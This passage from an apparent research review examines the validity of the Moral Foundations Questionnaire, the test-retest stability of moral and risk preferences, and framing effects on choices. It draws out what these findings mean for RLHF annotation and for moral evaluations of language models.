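The most damaging test comes from Iurino and Saucier, who gave a 20-item version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 8,055 students in 27 countries. They divided the countries into three sets of nine to develop a model in one set and check it in the next. In all nine countries of the first set, the five-foundation model produced a correlation above 1 between at least one pair of foundations. Such a correlation is impossible, and it usually means that a model treats groups of items as measuring different things when people answer them in much the same way. When Iurino and Saucier regrouped the items based on people's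 answers, only ten of the 20 were most strongly tied to the foundation they were written for. The regrouped model ran in six of the nine countries in the second set but in only two of the nine in the third.

Other researchers have found different numbers of groups. Harper and Rhodes gave 428 British adults the original items plus nine about liberty, a foundation that Haidt and others had added later. They settled on three groups:

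- traditionalism, which combined most of the binding items
- compassion
- liberty

This three-group structure broadly held in a second British sample of 322 people. But Harper and Rhodes chose three groups partly by judgment. A statistical test had suggested five, and they dropped two because each contained only two or three items.

Zakharin and Bates instead proposed seven foundations. They kept care and fairness, split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, split purity into purity and sanctity, and narrowed authority to respect for hierarchy. The split in loyalty makes sense, since a person can stand by a guilty brother without feeling pride in the nation's history. Their model also includes broader factors, such as a general tendency to agree with items. A model with more parts fits data more easily, so it matters that this one also fitted four further samples, including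 people in the United States, Australia and China, with 9,225 participants in total.

Part of the problem is that the questionnaire uses two formats. Someone who tends to choose the high end of the relevance scale will give higher answers throughout the first half, whatever the foundation. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 464,229 people and found that a model fit much better when it let each answer depend on both its foundation and its format. The correction also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with other attitudes, so some published correlations based on uncorrected scores are probably too high or too low.

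In four samples with 8,005 people in total, Crone and Laham (2023) traced problems with the purity scale to a single item that acts as a proxy for being religious, presumably the one about whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. An atheist with strict views about purity has little reason to rate that item highly.

Five groups are a reasonable first description of how people, mostly in Western countries, answer these 30 questions, but they don't reliably describe answers from elsewhere. Even a perfect fit would not show that humans evolved five moral instincts, because when researchers write five sets of similar questions, the answers tend to form five groups anyway.

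### The revised questionnaire

Haidt, Graham and several colleagues accepted many of these criticisms and wrote a new questionnaire, presented in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023). They drafted 116 new items and, before the main test, cut them in stages to 36 using data from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They dropped the relevance format, so people now rate only how well each statement describes them.

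They also divided fairness into equality, the intuition that people should receive equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution. If two people build a shed and one does most of the work, splitting the payment in half would be equal, while paying the harder worker more would be proportional. A person can care about both, so a low score on one doesn't imply a high score on the other.

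The main test covered 3,902 people in 19 populations, and the six-foundation model had a CFI of 0.979. This is a large improvement, although it comes from researchers testing their own instrument, with only about 205 people per population. Independent tests have mostly agreed about the six foundations:

- In the United Kingdom and the United States, Zakharin and Bates (2023) confirmed the six but again found that loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation were separate.
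- In Türkiye, Dogruyol and colleagues (2024) also found that the six-foundation model fitted well in a sample of 1,099 people.
- In Ghana, *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reports a CFI of 0.980 among 1,049 trainee teachers.

The division between individualising and binding foundations has much weaker support. In the Ghanaian data, the two correlated at 0.97, which makes them almost impossible to tell apart. In Türkiye, a single dimension of morality summarised the six foundations about as well as two did. Claims that depend on this division are therefore poorly supported outside Western countries, even if the six narrower foundations are sound.

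The Ghanaian purity scale also had an internal consistency of only 0.58. The teachers took the questionnaire in English, an official language in Ghana, and the items may have meant different things to different people.

Comparing averages between countries requires scalar invariance as well as a good fit within each country. The original questionnaire failed tests of scalar invariance between Black and White Americans. Between Iran and the United States, it failed at every level of invariance, including the basic requirement that the same items belong together. Atari and colleagues tested the revised version in 19 populations using alignment, a method that tolerates some differences between countries as long as most items behave similarly. This standard is more realistic for that many populations, but it is also easier to meet.

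Gender differences found in one sample may not hold in another. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports that men scored higher on proportionality, loyalty and authority in Atari and colleagues' data. In Ghana, women scored higher on every foundation except loyalty, though mostly by very small amounts. The questionnaire passed the tests for comparing men and women there, so the different pattern is not obviously due to a measurement fault.

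### Do people keep the same scores?

Scores on the original questionnaire are fairly steady over a few weeks. In their 2011 study, Graham and colleagues retested 123 students after about five weeks and found correlations ranging from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity. With a correlation of 0.70, about a quarter of the people who score in the top half the first time will score in the bottom half the second time. The scores are therefore reliable enough for comparing large groups, but not for treating one person's score as fixed.

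Over longer periods, the evidence is less favourable. Zakharin and Bates cite work by Smith, Hatemi and colleagues, who used several samples and found that people's foundations were not stable over time. The same researchers found no evidence that the scores are heritable. This fits poorly with a theory of innate foundations but doesn't refute it, because a trait that evolution gave to everyone equally would also show no heritable differences.

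There is less evidence on whether people's answers to the revised questionnaire stay stable over time. Atari and colleagues did not list retesting the same people among their goals, and the Ghanaian researchers surveyed each teacher only once. The new version's better fit does not show whether a person would give the same answers next year.

### Rival accounts of morality

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation starts from the problems people must solve to live together. It identifies seven types of cooperation and a moral value for each: helping family, loyalty to the group, returning favours, bravery, deference, dividing things fairly and respecting property. Curry and colleagues argue that moral foundations theory leaves out areas such as heroism, merges areas that should be separate, and counts purity and care as foundations when neither is a distinct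 type of cooperation.

Dogruyol and colleagues compared questionnaires for the two theories in their Turkish sample. Both structures fitted the data well. The revised foundations questionnaire better explained characteristics such as religiosity and political ideology, while the cooperation questionnaire better predicted what people did with money. The cooperation questionnaire's total score correlated at 0.22 with how much people put into a shared pool, compared with 0.06 for the foundations questionnaire. Even 0.22 is a weak correlation, so neither questionnaire predicts well how a particular person will behave.

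The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues argue instead that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. On their account, people judge an act to be wrong when they see someone intentionally hurting a vulnerable victim, and cultures differ in their moral judgments because people disagree about what causes harm and who can suffer it. For example, someone who condemns flag-burning sees an injury to the nation, and someone who condemns sexual impurity sees damage to a soul or a family.

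The main disagreement is over whether people condemn acts that they see as harmless. Haidt and colleagues told people stories about disgusting or disrespectful acts that hurt nobody, and many still called them wrong. Gray's side replies that people perceive harm in such acts even when the experimenter says there is none. This is plausible, but it makes the harm theory difficult to test, because a supporter can always say that a person who condemns an act must have perceived some harm in it.

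The two views may not conflict much in practice. People could reach moral judgments by perceiving harm, while the foundations describe what they tend to see as harmful. A developer who needs to know which topics people moralise would still want a list of them.

Atari and colleagues defend moral foundations theory against its critics by pointing out that its founders never insisted on exactly five foundations and were mainly committed to morality being more than one thing. This is fair, but a theory that can add or split foundations whenever the data require it is hard to refute. The founders answer this objection with five criteria that any new foundation has to meet, including being widespread across cultures and producing automatic emotional reactions.

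Another defence is that the measurement failures matter less than they seem to. Harper and Rhodes cite work by Brandt, He and Bender (2020) suggesting that the lack of invariance doesn't change the conclusions about liberals and conservatives. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), using only the relevance items from Many Labs 2, also found that the five-foundation model fitted about equally well in Western and non-Western countries (CFI of 0.94 in each). These are good reasons to keep trusting the political finding, but weaker reasons to trust comparisons of average scores between individual countries, since pooling all non-Western countries can hide differences among them.

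### How AI researchers use the foundations

Researchers have given the questionnaire to language models in much the same way as to people. Abdulhai and colleagues (2023) tested models from the GPT-3 and PaLM families, compared their scores with those of human groups, and looked at which political groups the models most resembled. They could also use prompts to push a model towards a particular foundation, which changed its behaviour in a separate task about donating to charity.

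Researchers have also used the theory to label datasets. Hoover and colleagues (2020) used trained annotators to label about 35,000 tweets with the foundations each expressed, and Trager and colleagues (2022) did the same for about 16,000 Reddit comments, using categories that separate equality from proportionality. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes and colleagues collected about 292,000 everyday rules of behaviour and had crowd workers assign them to the five original foundations, among other labels. Developers can train classifiers on such data to estimate which foundations a new text appeals to.

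### What goes wrong if the categories are wrong

An evaluation based on the moral foundations measures only the values they cover. None of the 30 items in the original questionnaire mentions lying or stealing, so a team could use the whole questionnaire to produce what looks like a complete moral profile of a model and still learn nothing about its honesty, which is one of the three qualities in Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless".

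Merged categories cause a similar problem. Suppose one model scores 5 on equality and 1 on proportionality (reward according to merit), while another has the opposite scores. With equal numbers of items on each, both models get an average fairness score of 3, although they would give opposite advice about how to divide a bonus. Similarly, a classifier trained on a single "loyalty" label can't distinguish a post about standing by a brother from one about patriotism.

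Comparisons between a model and human groups are riskier still. If a model's scores are closer to the American average than to the Iranian one, this might reflect shared values, or just a similar way of answering these items. That problem also arises when comparing people in the two countries, but with a model, the items may not even measure the same thing as they do in a person. Psychologists test for that by looking at how answers vary across hundreds or thousands of people, but a model is in effect a single respondent. Researchers can produce many sets of answers by changing the prompt, but the variation then partly reflects the prompts they chose.

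For the same reasons, a model's "moral profile" is best read as a summary of its answers to one set of questions. The experiments by Voelkel and Brandt suggest checking a low authority score by repeating the items with specific authorities named, such as police officers, union leaders or climate scientists. If the score changes a lot, the original score wasn't measuring a general attitude to authority. Researchers should also look at how the model judges actual cases, because its ratings of what is morally relevant may predict its judgments no better than people's ratings predict theirs.

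RLHF from pairwise choices does not depend on the categories of moral foundations theory. Nobody has to decide whether an annotator preferred an answer because of care, purity or something that isn't on any list, so replacing the five foundations with seven would not change any recorded choice or fitted score. The categories matter only if a developer uses them for a related task, such as choosing which prompts to collect or checking that the annotators represent a range of values.

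The political findings are more relevant to RLHF than the categories are. Average differences between left and right are small, so the political mix of annotators probably matters little for most prompts, but it could matter much more when a prompt involves a political group. Annotators may judge an insult to a liberal professor differently from the same insult to a conservative one, depending on their own politics. A reward model trained on their pooled choices would learn whichever view was more common among the annotators the developer hired.

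## Do people give the same answer when asked the same question again?

Even a politically balanced group of annotators may give different labels when asked again a week later. A developer who collects only one answer per person can't tell how often that would happen. Psychologists have measured it in other settings by asking the same people identical questions days, months or years apart.

Researchers have found that people almost always repeat an easy moral choice, but reverse a hard one roughly a fifth of the time within two weeks. People's general values change only slowly over a decade, although a single questionnaire measures them poorly.

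### Moral dilemmas

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people only by causing the death of one, such as by diverting a runaway trolley. *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer et al., 2017) compared the yes-or-no answers that 122 adults gave to five dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. In two further experiments, each participant made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to influence such answers. People who were more willing than others to sacrifice one person for many in one context tended to be more willing in the other contexts too, and averages over many judgments were almost perfectly consistent.

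Single judgments are less dependable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. They changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and a judgment counted as reversed if it crossed the midpoint. The table shows four of the six dilemmas.

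| What would save the five | Correlation between sessions | People who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting poisonous gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 20% |
| Killing one fellow hostage | 0.66 | 16% |
| Pushing a large man off a footbridge | 0.72 | 10% |
| Killing a healthy patient for organs | 0.61 | 8% |

The organ dilemma had the fewest reversals of the six but the second-lowest correlation. Presumably almost everyone rejects killing the patient, so people differ too little for a high correlation, as with the Stroop task.

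Across all six dilemmas, the average correlation was again 0.66 and the average reversal rate was 14%. When people reversed, they moved by 3.6 points on average, so most reversals were not small slips across the midpoint. The reversals were also spread across many participants rather than coming mostly from a few erratic people, with 54% reversing at least one answer, usually only one or two.

People may change their answers for good reasons, such as having thought about a dilemma or discussed it with a friend. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of the participants a third time. Someone who has been persuaded should keep the new answer, but the odds of reversing between the second and third sessions were about five times as high for people who had reversed between the first two. Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any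 dilemma, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Scores for open-minded thinking didn't predict who would reverse. People are often wrong about why they changed an answer, so thought and discussion may have played a larger part than participants reported, but they probably weren't the main cause.

Answers may also change because the dilemmas are difficult. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to the dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Rehren had expected the answers to the dilemmas to be less stable.

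### Choosing who gets a kidney

Choosing between two options is closer to RLHF than judging whether somebody should act, as people do in sacrificial dilemmas. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time. The results come from the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

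On three of the repeated pairs, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three contested pairs, people made their usual choice only 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these, patient A had an elderly dependent and had waited longer, but patient B would gain twice as many years of life and be able to work more. Patient A received 53% of all choices.

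Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give the same answer in two sessions only about 76% of the time. They will make their usual choice in both sessions with probability 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and the opposite choice in both with probability 0.14 × 0.14, or 0.02.

That calculation assumes all participants were equally consistent, but they were not. If half of them were perfectly consistent and the other half made their usual choice 72% of the time, the average would still be 86%, but answers from two sessions would match about 80% of the time. The actual spread was similar. A developer who asked everyone twice about a contested pair should therefore expect about a fifth of the answers to change.

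The measure also makes inconsistent people look more consistent than they are. A person's "usual choice" is whichever they made more often, so nobody can score below 50%, and chance puts most scores above that. Someone who flipped a coin each of the 20 times a pair was presented would score 59% on average.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of the instability. Participants saw a confirmation window after every choice and went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. They also took longer to decide when they departed from their usual choice. On the pair described above, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual ones.

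A better explanation is that people change their answers when they value the two options almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each detail, and from that the score they implicitly gave each patient. On contested pairs, people were less consistent when the two scores were closer. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. In that model, an 86% chance of choosing one option corresponds to a score difference of 1.8, and a 99% chance to a difference of 4.6. So some inconsistency is compatible with perfectly stable values, and the standard reward model already allows for it.

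Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions matched on 80% of possible pairs for two models of the same person, and on 73% for models of two different people. The real gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others is probably wider than seven points, because the models of the same person used one session each and were less precise than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. Even for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the predictions of single-session models matched only 89% of the time.

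In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 404 people, three to five sessions per person and eight details per patient. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but did not complete three sessions, so the final group may be more conscientious than most.

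The team then trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate of a neural network based on the Bradley–Terry model was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because even a model that always predicted a person's usual choices would be wrong 14% of the time if the person departed from those choices 14% of the time. But constant random noise would not explain why predictions for the least stable group also grew worse as the test questions got further from the training session, a trend that was clear in three of four comparisons.

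Some participants relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to discount the later answers in the first case and favour them in the second, but can't tell which happened from the choices alone, as Keswani and colleagues point out.

### Attitudes to risk

People's reports of their own attitudes to risk are more repeatable than their choices involving real money, although many economists trust the choices more because people lose nothing by describing themselves inaccurately. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of three kinds: questionnaires, tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and questions about habits such as smoking and gambling. After six months, 109 of them repeated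 all the measures. The average retest correlation was 0.68 for questionnaires, 0.65 for habits and 0.46 for tasks.

People's results on one task also barely predicted their results on another. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.08, so a person who looks cautious when choosing lotteries may look reckless when pumping up a virtual balloon that could burst. A general factor summarising what the questionnaires and habits had in common was much more stable, with a retest correlation of 0.85, but it predicted almost nothing about how people behaved in the tasks.

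A much larger analysis supports this ranking. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of attitudes to risk, from 579,114 people. Random error lowers a retest correlation however soon the retest comes, while real change lowers it further as time passes. Their model uses this difference to estimate reliability, the correlation a retest would show before anyone had changed. Reliability was 0.61 for self-described attitudes and 0.60 for habits, but only 0.25 for tasks, which makes a task a poor guide to who is cautious even on the day they take it.

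Among habits, reliability was 0.91 for smoking but 0.18 for questions about ethical behaviour, so observing what people do can be very reliable if the behaviour is frequent and easy to count.

Low reliability doesn't fully explain why different measures of risk preference disagree. In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how strongly measures correlated. Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct a preference during each task from its layout and cues, and Pedroni (2017) reached a similar conclusion after finding that people switched decision strategies between tasks. But tasks may also measure things other than risk preference, such as skill with numbers, and the sums at stake are usually small.

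Self-reports could be stable merely because people have a fixed picture of themselves. Frey and colleagues respond with evidence about impulsivity, a related trait. Questionnaire scores correlate at about 0.5 with the judgments of people who know the person, while task scores correlate with those judgments at about 0.1. This makes pure self-deception unlikely. For value learning, it means a few choices in an artificial task may reveal less about a person than asking them.

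### General values over twelve years

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) also tracked the broad values in Schwartz's theory, such as security, self-direction and power, in 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. People's scores on a value correlated at 0.53 on average between neighbouring waves of the survey, which were one to three years apart, and at 0.44 over the full twelve years.

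A correlation of 0.44 looks like a lot of change, but most of the shortfall was there from the start. Suppose that answers always contain the same share of error, and that people's real values drift at a constant rate. Then:

correlation after t years = reliability × s^t

where s is the correlation between people's real values in one year and the next. Neighbouring waves were two years apart on average, so 0.53 = reliability × s² and 0.44 = reliability × s¹². Solving these gives a reliability of about 0.55 and an s of about 0.98. On this estimate, people's real values in 2008 and 2020 correlated at about 0.8. This is a rough calculation, but it fits the separate waves well: correlations were about 0.54 after one year and 0.525 after three.

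Young adults changed more than older adults. The twelve-year correlation averaged 0.34 among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, and 0.47 among Baby-boomers. As they aged, Millennials gave less weight to stimulation and power and more to security and self-direction. A system that learned a 20-year-old's values would need updating sooner than one that learned a 60-year-old's.

Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and 2020, and found an average correlation of 0.61. That figure partly reflects an order most people share, with kindness near the top and power near the bottom. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* shows how much this shared order can raise the correlation. Teenagers' value profiles correlated at 0.66 over three years, but at only 0.45 when the researchers looked only at what was distinctive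 about each person.

At least some of the change in people's values appears to be real. In the four long-term studies in *The Structure of Value Change*, compatible values tended to rise or fall together, while conflicting values moved in opposite directions. Independent errors on each question would not produce that pattern, though a passing mood might. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's descriptions of a person's values were as stable over three years as the person's own, so the stability is probably not just a matter of self-image.

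### Empty minds or poor questions?

The oldest dispute about unstable answers is about politics. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960 to argue that many had no real opinion on the issues and answered almost at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes.

Individual answers changed a great deal, but the national totals hardly moved. If people were really changing their minds, their changes had to cancel out almost exactly. Real changes should also have accumulated over time, making answers four years apart less strongly correlated than answers two years apart, but the two correlations were about the same.

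Converse proposed a simple model in which some people hold fixed opinions and everyone else guesses. If 30% have fixed opinions, 70% guess, and the public splits evenly on the question, answers from any two interviews will correlate at 0.30, however far apart the interviews are. Yet 65% of people will give the same answer both times, because half of the guessers will repeat their answer by chance. The model fitted very well for one question, which asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, but it fitted others less closely.

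In 1975, Christopher Achen argued that poor questions could produce the same flat pattern. A person with a definite view may still waver over how a vaguely worded item applies to it. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, supported this by averaging many questions on the same broad topic, which removed much of the apparent instability. If single questions have a retest correlation of 0.40, and ten of them measure the same attitude with independent errors, their average should have a retest correlation of:

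(10 × 0.40) / (1 + 9 × 0.40) = 0.87

*Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* used a more elaborate statistical model on surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. It also found considerable stability, even among less politically sophisticated people.

Averaging can't settle the dispute by itself. Someone who has real views on four economic questions and guesses on six others may still have a fairly stable average because the guesses tend to cancel out. A stable average shows that a person leans left or right on economics, but not that they have a view on rent control. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) supported Converse's side, finding that people hold stable views mainly when they know which positions usually go together and agree with their party.

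John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people have several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. Such a person is neither guessing nor reporting a settled opinion, and may not give the same answer twice even if the question is better worded.

### Telling noise from change and from having no preference

Each explanation predicts a different combination of results:

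| Why answers differ | Retest correlation as time passes | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a real preference | Low at first, then flat | One answer clearly wins over many repeats |
| A real change of mind | High at first, then falls | The new answer lasts, and related answers change too |
| No preference | Low at first, then flat | Neither answer wins over many repeats |

Retests at several intervals can therefore separate real change from noise and from having no preference, but they can't separate the last two from each other. Lauderdale and colleagues accept this limit in their analysis of political opinions. They divide the variation in people's answers into ideology, stable personal quirks and instability, which includes both measurement error and non-attitudes (answers from people who have no real opinion).

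Asking the same question many times helps distinguish a real preference from a random choice. A person who flips a coin 20 times will get the same side at least 16 times only about 1% of the time, so someone who picks the same patient 17 times out of 20 almost certainly isn't choosing at random. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, individual scores on the contested pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, which suggests that some people had a firm preference about a pair and others had none. Twenty repeats would be impractical for most datasets. Offering "no preference" as an answer is easier, though some people will use it to avoid a hard decision.

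Neither method shows that a preference existed before the first question. A participant who decides in the first session to favour whoever has waited longest, and then sticks to that rule, will appear to have stable preferences. Another participant may think carefully and still choose inconsistently because they consider the two patients equally deserving. A system that records this as a preference for one patient misrepresents their judgment.

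### What a single answer can support

With one answer per person, all of these cases look the same in the data. This hardly matters on an easy pair. On a contested pair, an answer is still evidence of what the person usually prefers, but about one in seven answers will be the opposite of that preference. Developers can't simply discard contested pairs, because those show how people trade one value against another. When one patient is better off on every count, everyone prefers that patient, so their choice doesn't show whether waiting time matters more than years of life.

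If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, asking them three times and taking the majority would identify that answer about 95% of the time. This would be worthwhile for an assistant that adapts to one user. It wouldn't help with someone who has no preference, because their majority answer would be as random as a single answer.

Group averages are much steadier, because individual departures mostly cancel out. In the Dutch study, the average importance of achievement barely changed in twelve years, although individuals' scores in 2008 and 2020 correlated at only 0.41. The same thing happens with annotators. Suppose that 60 out of 100 usually prefer answer A, 40 usually prefer B, and all of them make their usual choice 86% of the time. The expected share of votes for A is:

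0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.57

If the developer asked the same 100 people again, about 24 would change their answer, but the total would typically stay within three or four of 57. With 10,000 people, the percentage would hardly change.

A stable average can still be wrong. Here, 60% of people usually prefer A, but the average settles at 57% because noise pulls any majority towards an even split. The score difference fitted by the Bradley–Terry model falls from 0.41 to 0.29. More annotators would only make the 57% more precise. Retesting a small sample would help more. If answers match across two sessions 76% of the time, people give their usual answer 86% of the time, and the developer can estimate the share who usually prefer A as (0.57 − 0.14) / (0.86 − 0.14), or about 60%.

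The correction assumes that everyone is equally consistent and that one person's departures from their usual answer are unrelated to another's. If the instructions or a recent news story push most annotators the same way, these departures no longer cancel out and the average shifts. A retest under the same conditions may not reveal the shift.

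## How much does the wording of a choice change what people choose?

Psychologists test how much the wording of a question influences people by describing the same options in different ways and comparing the answers. Describing outcomes as gains or losses has a large, repeatable effect on what people choose, and so does the kind of answer a question asks for. Bad smells and clean hands, which psychologists once thought could change moral judgments, seem to have little or no effect.

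### The disease problem

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Share choosing the certain programme |
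|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Both rows describe the same programmes. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, and a 1/3 chance that everyone is saved is also a 1/3 chance that nobody dies. The certain and risky programmes also save the same number of people on average, since 1/3 × 600 = 200. People can reasonably choose either programme depending on how cautious they are, but the change in wording gives them no reason to switch.

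Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain but accept it to escape a loss. If a developer used these choices as preference labels, the Bradley–Terry model would score the certain programme 0.94 higher than the risky one with the first wording and 1.27 lower with the second.

### Does "200 will be saved" mean exactly 200?

Some critics deny that the two versions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme saves 200 or more people in the first version but 200 or fewer in the second, so it makes sense to choose it only in the first.

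David Mandel tested this objection in 2014. The framing effect vanished when he added "exactly" to the numbers and returned when he added "at least". Most of his participants said they read the standard wording as "at least". But Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) still found a framing effect after removing the ambiguity. Ambiguous wording probably explains part of the effect in some versions of the problem, but the conflicting results make it hard to say how much.

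Even if Mandel is entirely right, this shows only that the participants weren't being irrational. A developer would still have collected opposite answers to two questions the developer thought were the same.

### How well the effects replicate

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability* (Many Labs 1), gave the disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples. They set the story in each participant's own country. The effect size (d) was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study. If people chose the two programmes about equally often overall, a d of 0.60 means the wording shifted choices by roughly 29 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original. The effect was significant in 86% of the samples, and its size varied between samples no more than chance would produce.

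Many Labs 1 also repeated other experiments in which a small change to the questions or their surroundings was supposed to alter people's answers:

| What the researchers changed | Original d | New d |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes described as gains or losses | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| "Allow" or "forbid" in a question about speeches against democracy | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| Low or high numbers of hours as answer options for time spent watching television | 0.50 | 0.49 |
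| Order of two questions about admitting foreign reporters | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| An American flag in photographs shown beforehand | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| A faint picture of banknotes behind an earlier page of questions | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The first four changes were to the questions or the answer options, and all four effects replicated. In the original 1941 study on free speech, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The two answers mean the same thing, although "forbid" sounds harsher. The flag and the banknotes were unrelated to the questions that followed, and neither had any detectable effect.

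Monin and Oppenheimer point out in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* that repeating one scenario in 36 places shows that people across those places respond to it, but not that they respond the same way to other scenarios built on the same idea.

Many Labs 2, by Klein and colleagues, tested a different scenario, about shopping. Participants imagined buying one cheap and one expensive item, and could save a small sum by going to another branch of the shop 20 minutes away. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 version, the items cost $15 and $125, and the saving was $5. The total bill would fall from $140 to $135 whichever item was on sale, yet 68% of people said they would make the trip for a discount on the cheap item and only 29% for one on the expensive item. Many Labs 2 repeated the experiment with 7,228 people and updated prices, and the figures were 49%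 and 32%, an effect size of d = 0.40. The gap shrank from 39 points to 17 but was still clear.

### Framing in moral judgment

People judge the same moral choice differently depending on whether it is described in positive or negative terms. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments on this effect from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. When different people saw each version, the average effect size (d) was 0.50, a gap of about 24 percentage points on an evenly divided question. The effect was similar for students and non-students, and for people tested online and in person.

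However, the published studies were not a fair sample. Small studies with weak results were missing, and suspiciously many results were barely statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues used a method that adds hypothetical missing studies until small studies scatter evenly around the average. Adding 93 studies lowered the estimate to 0.22, or about 11 points.

That correction probably goes too far for the disease problem. Many Labs 1 estimated the effect at 0.60, slightly higher than the uncorrected 0.55 that McDonald and colleagues found, and selective publication can't have inflated its estimate because it reported every sample's result. The figure of 0.22 may be closer to the truth for other moral questions, but the meta-analysis contains much less evidence about them, since about 85% of the effects in its comparison of scenarios came from the disease problem or close variants.

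Results from other dilemmas are mixed. In 1996, Petrinovich and O'Neill found that people were more willing to divert a runaway trolley if the question mentioned saving the five workers instead of killing the one. But *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a more recent trolley experiment with 1,040 participants, reports no significant difference in what people chose under different framings.

Changing the moral term in a question, for example from "right" to "permitted", also seems to matter little. O'Hara and colleagues (2010) found that it made only small differences to people's answers. *It's not right but it's permitted* objects that participants in that study saw every version of the question and may have guessed the study's purpose, which would have encouraged them to answer consistently.

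### The order of moral cases

Philosophers often use "framing effect" more broadly, to include the effect of seeing the same cases in a different order. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) collects many examples. In one, by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged that case first, but only 78% did after judging a case in which someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Order made no clear difference to the footbridge case, where 46% accepted the push in one order and 48% in the other.

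*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such experiments, also found that order affects borderline cases most and that an earlier case tends to make later judgments stricter but not more lenient. The review found some publication bias but concluded that the order effect was probably real.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to stop the order of cases from affecting people's moral judgments. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers have argued about this principle for centuries. Among the philosophers in the study, 62% endorsed it if they had first judged cases of killing as a side effect, compared with 46% if they had first judged cases of killing as a means.

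Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order and framing of scenarios affected philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's, even among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue or a stable opinion about it. Developers are therefore unlikely to remove these effects by hiring better-educated annotators.

### When the way of asking reverses the answer

Researchers can also keep the description the same and change the kind of answer they ask for, which directly tests procedure invariance. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found a famous violation, called a preference reversal, in gambling experiments where people chose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they had rejected.

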